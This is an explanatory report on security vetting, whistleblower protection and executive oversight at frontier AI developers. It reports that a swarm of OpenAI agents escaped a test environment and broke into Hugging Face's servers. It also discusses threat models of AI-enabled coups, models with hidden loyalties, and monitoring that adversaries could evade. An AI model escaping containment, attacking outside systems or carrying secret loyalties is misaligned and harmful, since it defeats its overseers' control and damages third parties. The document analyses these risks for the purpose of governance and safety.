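The nuclear weapons laboratories show that an employer can recruit good scientists even if it requires clearances. Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore bring in students and postdoctoral researchers on unclassified projects, often let them publish, and move some into classified work once they are cleared. New staff can begin in open areas while they wait for a clearance. This requires a large body of unclassified research worth doing, which an AI developer could provide by giving newcomers released models to study. Defense contractors rely more on hiring people who already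 hold clearances, and compete hard for them. That would not work for AI developers at first, because few leading AI researchers hold clearances.

The laboratories' success is weaker evidence than it looks because it doesn't account for people who never applied. The laboratories also face less competition for staff. A physicist who wants to work on nuclear weapons in the United States has to get a clearance, but a machine learning researcher can choose among several companies that don't require one.

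### Whether pay and interesting work make up for it

Defenders of strict vetting reply that frontier developers offer more money and more interesting problems than almost anyone else, so people will put up with the forms and interviews. Recent hiring gives this some support. OpenAI restricted staff to projects they had permission for and still nearly doubled its number of researchers and engineers each year. Anthropic requires a colleague's approval for access to model weights and monitors its staff for insider risk, yet in 2025 it hired 22 people for every one who left. Whatever their drawbacks, these controls haven't produced a visible shortage of applicants.

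The wider job market helps the developers as well. SignalFire found that hiring at large technology companies was 25% below its 2019 level, and hiring of new graduates about 65% below. A young engineer with few other offers will probably fill in a long questionnaire. The developers also have plenty of recruiters to guide applicants through it. Human resources and recruiting make up 9.2% of staff across six AI companies. At that share, a company of Anthropic's size would have nearly 500 people in these roles.

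But a clearance requires much more of people than these controls do, and the researchers developers most want have the best alternatives. In June 2026 Google lost Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic within a day of each other. Such researchers can take equal pay and equally good work from a rival without waiting eight months for clearance to start. High pay therefore compensates for vetting only when competitors impose similar rules, which is an argument for a common standard. Even a common standard would not cover start-ups. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo at DeepMind, left after nearly 13 years and raised $1.1 billion in his start-up's first funding round, enough to hire many people who don't want to disclose their foreign relatives.

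## Dissent and the vetting of leaders

Even if a developer made its vetting faster and more accurate, managers could still use the security rules against employees who report danger, and the rules might not bind the executives in charge of them.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI asked METR to investigate. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, was OpenAI's technical contact for METR. His colleague Mikita Balesni worked on the investigation and was also trying to get several AI companies to commit to keeping their models' written reasoning readable, so that people could monitor it. Jasmine Wang was a program manager on the safety team. OpenAI dismissed all three around the start of October.

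OpenAI first accused the three researchers it fired of handling sensitive information outside company procedures, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. A week later, it called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator. But Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) notes that OpenAI has not disclosed what information it thinks they mishandled and did not directly answer when asked which policies they broke.

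The three researchers describe different reasons for their firing. Korbak says OpenAI told him, in a meeting and not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Wang says the company cited her access to an executive's email. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three say she had that access for recruiting, asked the IT department to remove it, and told the executive within minutes when she opened a sensitive message by mistake. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

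OpenAI reportedly acted after checking their personal phones. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats wrote to the company about this in late October. The check found disappearing Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the safety group Redwood Research. Many people use disappearing messages for ordinary privacy, but the setting also destroyed evidence that could have settled the dispute in either side's favor.

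No outside body has checked either account. The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside OpenAI, but their letter says Balesni shared materials after removing sensitive details. Part of the disagreement may be over who decides what is sensitive. Korbak and colleagues say 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition to pace AI development. The company is not known to have punished them as a group, which gives some support to its denial of retaliation.

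The dismissals could frighten other staff even if OpenAI was justified. An employee who sees colleagues dismissed after working closely with METR, with no published account of what they did wrong, can't tell which conversations are safe. The researchers asked OpenAI for clear rules on working with outside safety groups. Such rules would also help the company's security team by making violations easier to show.

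OpenAI has faced this accusation before. It fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024, officially for leaking, after he shared a brainstorming document with outside researchers. He says the company told him it was firing him instead of warning him because of a memo he had sent the board about weak security. If his account is right, OpenAI used an information-security rule to punish him for raising a security concern. OpenAI has denied that his security concerns led to his dismissal.

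### What the law protects

California law generally protects employees who report wrongdoing to the government or inside their company. It doesn't protect disclosures to private groups or the press, according to Charlie Bullock of LawAI, whom Nolan quotes in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (2026). Bullock says the law probably shouldn't protect disclosures to outside safety organizations, but that this doesn't make OpenAI's firings right.

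California's SB 53 extends the usual whistleblower protection to reports of some dangers even when no law has been broken. It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It also protects reports that the developer has broken SB 53.

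Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and brief officers and directors every quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director, the company must leave that person out of the briefing. OpenAI already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" in 2024, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024).

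Korbak and Balesni probably count as covered employees under SB 53, but METR is not among the recipients the law lists. To use the law, they would have to show that something they told a manager or an official about a catastrophic danger contributed to their dismissal. OpenAI would then have to prove by clear and convincing evidence, a heavy burden, that it would have dismissed them anyway. An ordinary product engineer who noticed the same danger wouldn't be covered, because the definition includes only people with risk-related jobs. It also excludes contractors.

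Federal law offers less protection. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects someone who gives a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. It doesn't protect an employee who discloses one because they think a lawful training run is dangerous. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover contractors as well as employees, and would protect reports of security lapses that could let foreigners acquire the technology. It would have covered a memo like Aschenbrenner's. But it would protect only reports made to the government or to people higher up in the company, so it wouldn't protect contact with METR either.

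Internal reports can also fail. The House Democrats' letter, citing The New York Times, says two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move quickly so the models could ship on time. An employee who gets that answer through the approved channel has a strong motive to try METR next.

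### How classified programs handle complaints

American intelligence agencies have had to give staff a way to report wrongdoing without publishing secrets. Under a 1998 law, an intelligence employee with an "urgent concern" takes it to an inspector general, an official who investigates the agency from within. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint is credible, and the head of the agency then has seven days to pass it to the congressional intelligence committees. A 2012 presidential directive and a 2014 law forbid agencies from revoking a clearance in retaliation for reporting wrongdoing.

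The system of protected channels for dissent has failed in several ways. Thomas Drake, an executive at the National Security Agency, helped the Pentagon's inspector general examine a wasteful surveillance program, spoke to congressional staff, and later talked to a newspaper reporter. In 2010 prosecutors charged him with ten felonies, but their case collapsed, and he pleaded guilty to one misdemeanor over his use of a computer. John Crane, a senior official in the inspector general's office, later accused colleagues of revealing Drake's identity to the Justice Department, which would mean that investigators found him partly through the protected channel.

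In 2019 an intelligence officer complained about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. The inspector general judged the complaint credible and urgent, but the acting Director of National Intelligence did not send it to Congress within the seven-day limit, and Congress received it only after a public fight. Trump dismissed the inspector general the following April, saying he had lost confidence in him.

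Less famous complaints may do even worse. In 2018, the Daily Beast reported on an internal review of 190 retaliation claims at six agencies. The review found that the agencies had ruled for the whistleblower only once, in a case that took 742 days. Some of the other claims were surely weak, but a success rate of about 0.5% gives an honest employee little reason to trust the process. Contractors such as Edward Snowden lacked comparable protection until Congress extended it to them in 2018.

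Classifying AI research would expose AI staff to these weaknesses. If the government adopted Arnold's plan to treat the most dangerous models as state secrets, an engineer who described one to California's attorney general, as SB 53 allows, could be committing a federal crime. Congress would have to include a replacement reporting channel in the law that classified the models.

### Clearances withdrawn for political reasons

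J. Robert Oppenheimer is the best-known victim of a politicized clearance decision. He had opposed a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb, and in 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission withdrew his clearance, relying largely on Communist links that the Army had known about when it cleared him. The Energy Department annulled that decision in 2022, 55 years after his death, because the commission had broken its own rules.

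In recent cases, the government has withdrawn clearances without a hearing. In April 2025 President Trump revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, whom he had dismissed as head of the government's cybersecurity agency in 2020 after Krebs contradicted his claims of a stolen election. The same order suspended clearances held by other people at SentinelOne, the security company where Krebs worked, and Krebs resigned within days. In August 2025 the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, revoked the clearances of 37 current and former officials, accusing them of politicizing or leaking intelligence. They included Vinh Nguyen, a senior data scientist at the NSA who worked on AI.

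These orders named critics and people who had worked on politically contentious matters, and the administration issued them without the individual weighing of evidence that the adjudicative guidelines require. It described them as security measures, and a president has wide authority over clearances. Courts provide a limited remedy. The Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that an outside board reviewing a federal employee's dismissal could not second-guess the clearance decision behind it. But in December 2025 a judge blocked the summary revocation of a clearance held by Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers, while leaving the government free to use its normal procedures against him.

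SentinelOne's experience is the closest example of what an AI company might face if its staff needed clearances to use a research model. Its other employees attracted the president's attention only because they worked with Krebs. A company that ran its own vetting would avoid this risk, but its executives could then withdraw access for their own reasons.

### Why a short access list concentrates power

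Limiting a dangerous model to a few people reduces the number who could steal it, but it also gives those few a capability that nobody else has. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) develops the worry that people in this position could use AI to seize power. Anyone who has seized power in the past has needed soldiers, officials and engineers to cooperate, and enough refusals could stop the attempt. AI systems that could do the work of these people would remove the need to persuade them.

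An organization's leaders could openly build AI systems that obey only them. Someone could give a model a secret loyalty that survives testing. A few people could have exclusive access to models that are unusually good at hacking, persuasion, weapons design or strategy. The head of an AI project is well placed to create all three dangers, because that person may control the training, the computing power and the list of users at once.

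A short list also leaves fewer witnesses. Suppose an executive misuses a model in a way that everyone on the list would notice, and each person independently has a 5% chance of reporting it. The table shows the chance that at least one person reports it, and the last column shows the same chance if fear of dismissal reduces each person's chance to 1%.

| People who would notice | Chance of a report if each has a 5% chance | Chance of a report if each has a 1% chance |
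|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 63% |
| 20 | 64% | 18% |
| 5 | 23% | 5% |

The numbers are invented, and real colleagues influence one another, so one report may prompt others, or everyone may stay silent. But the example illustrates how the two problems combine. If a company cuts the list from 100 people to 5 and also frightens its staff, the chance of exposure falls from near certainty to almost zero.

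Davidson and colleagues' argument depends on AI systems becoming able to replace most of the people a coup needs. Current models do much of the coding at frontier developers, but running a government or an army also takes physical force and public obedience. Smaller abuses require much less. An executive could use an unreleased model to find flaws in a rival's network or search employees' messages for critics.

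The proposed limits apply to leaders as well as junior staff. Developers would train even their internal models to refuse to help with a coup, whoever asks, and would have others test the models for hidden loyalties. Security would have to be strong enough to stop senior insiders from tampering with training. Several independent groups would get access to powerful capabilities, so that no faction had them alone. Companies would also tell outsiders more about what their models can do and how the companies use them.

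### Vetting the people in charge

Vetting works poorly on founders and chief executives because the people who would have to refuse them usually report to them. Investigators can still ask about debts and foreign contacts, but a security chief who found something alarming would have to take it to the person it concerned or bypass that person and go to the board.

Even government clearance rules give powerful executives some leeway. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that lawyers for SpaceX had advised against seeking a higher clearance for Elon Musk, because applying would raise questions about his drug use and contacts with foreign officials. He kept his Top Secret clearance, and the company continued its classified work. Vetting should also consider that foreign intelligence services may target leaders.

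Leaders could do harm without being targets or conspirators. A chief executive who sincerely believes the company must win a race can order a safeguard removed, and may see the employee who objects as disloyal.

### Appeals and outside judges

Executive Order 12968 gives most people who lose a federal clearance a written explanation, a chance to see the evidence as far as secrecy permits, and an appeal to a panel of at least three people, two of them from outside the security field. An AI company could do the same with little disruption, since the employee could lose access to research models immediately and keep working on released ones until the panel decided.

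Such a process would have helped in the OpenAI dispute. Korbak and colleagues say OpenAI never told them about allegations concerning a memo for the board, so they had no chance to answer. A panel could have heard OpenAI's reasons in private, without publishing anything sensitive. But most American employers can dismiss people at will, so an employee could win back access and still lose the job. The appeal therefore has to cover dismissals for alleged security violations as well as lost access.

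The panel's independence matters more than its procedure. A panel of executives would probably agree with the executive who brought the case. Outsiders paid by the company are better, especially if they serve fixed terms that the chief executive can't cut short. They would also need enough technical knowledge to judge whether a description of a model's reasoning was a trade secret or a safety finding, and most people who have it work for a developer or hope to.

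### Writing disclosure into the access agreement

Federal nondisclosure agreements must state that they don't override employees' rights to report wrongdoing to Congress or an inspector general. A developer's access agreement could include a similar statement and name the people an employee may tell, such as a board member, the state attorney general and an approved evaluator. It could also specify what must stay out of such reports. Korbak and OpenAI would then both have known whether his conversations with METR were within the rules.

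Staff at several AI companies asked for something like this in the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter, which VentureBeat published in full. The signatories wanted an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They accepted that employees should use this channel first once it existed, and asked companies not to punish people who went public after it had failed. A developer is unlikely to agree to the last request, since the employee would decide whether the channel had failed. A deadline would make that decision less subjective. If the board hadn't answered within, say, 30 days, the employee could go to the approved evaluator.

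Anonymity is harder to promise at a company with good access controls. If only five people can open a file, a report that quotes it has five possible authors, and access logs may show which of them opened it recently. The people who run the reporting channel should be able to see the security team's searches of those logs, because otherwise an executive could use the insider-threat program to find the person who complained.

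### Rules and logs that reach executives

A two-person rule binds an executive only if the second person can safely refuse. Even the nuclear two-person rule does not bind the president, who alone can order a launch. The officers who carry out the order verify that it is genuine but have no authority to veto it. At an AI company, an executive's request to remove safeguards or copy weights could require approval from someone whom only the board can dismiss. The software would have to enforce this requirement and prevent administrators from waiving it on the executive's instructions.

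Someone other than leaders' own subordinates should also read the logs of what leaders do with unrestricted models. At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee could do this. The OpenAI Foundation says the committee governs safety and security practices across the company. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, points out that OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware require directors to consider only its mission, not stockholders' financial interests, in safety and security decisions. The committee would still need a copy of the logs that executives couldn't edit and staff to read it.

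A board's check on an executive can fail when staff side with the executive. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, he returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. The employees overcame the board's decision with the kind of collective power that *AI-Enabled Coups* warns AI may erode. A board that could show staff evidence of misuse might fare better, although the 2023 dispute was not about misuse of a model.

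A chief executive can't fire outside auditors for giving offense but can cut off their access. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research six days to look into the Hugging Face breach, which critics thought was too little, according to Nolan. Altman promised in September to give independent evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The dismissed researchers feared that OpenAI would use their case as a reason to limit that access. A contract that fixed the auditors' access for a year, and required the company to tell a regulator if it ended early, would at least make retaliation visible.

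### What security teams would reply

People responsible for security have good reasons to resist uncontrolled disclosure. An employee who warns outsiders that a model's monitoring fails in a certain way also tells a hostile state how to avoid that monitoring. A report on why a new architecture is hard to supervise may reveal how to build it. The person disclosing usually has only part of the information, and may not know that a detail they consider harmless fills a gap in what an adversary already knows. Chelsea Manning's leak included reports that named Afghans who had helped American forces, though their names were not part of any wrongdoing she wanted to expose.

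Outside safety groups also tend to have smaller security teams than frontier developers, so a spy might steal the information from them more easily. A dishonest employee could also claim to be a whistleblower after getting caught. And if every security dismissal leads to a public campaign and a letter from Congress, managers may hesitate to remove a dangerous employee. OpenAI had reason to fear leaks, since it found the hidden recorder in its conference room at almost the same time as it dismissed the researchers.

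These arguments support controlling where a report goes and what it contains, but not leaving employees without anyone outside the management chain to report to. An evaluator that a developer already trusts with a model can usually receive a warning about that model without learning much new, and can keep the training recipe out of anything it publishes. A warning about the recipe itself is harder to handle, and the employee might have to show the recipe to a government reviewer in a secure room.

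Security teams could argue that a short access list makes executives easier to supervise, because an auditor can read most of the logs from ten users but not from 3,000. That holds only if the auditor can also read the chief executive's logs. A company can also let more people see its usage records than it allows to run the model without safeguards. A safety researcher without access to a helpful-only model could then still notice that an executive has been running one at night.
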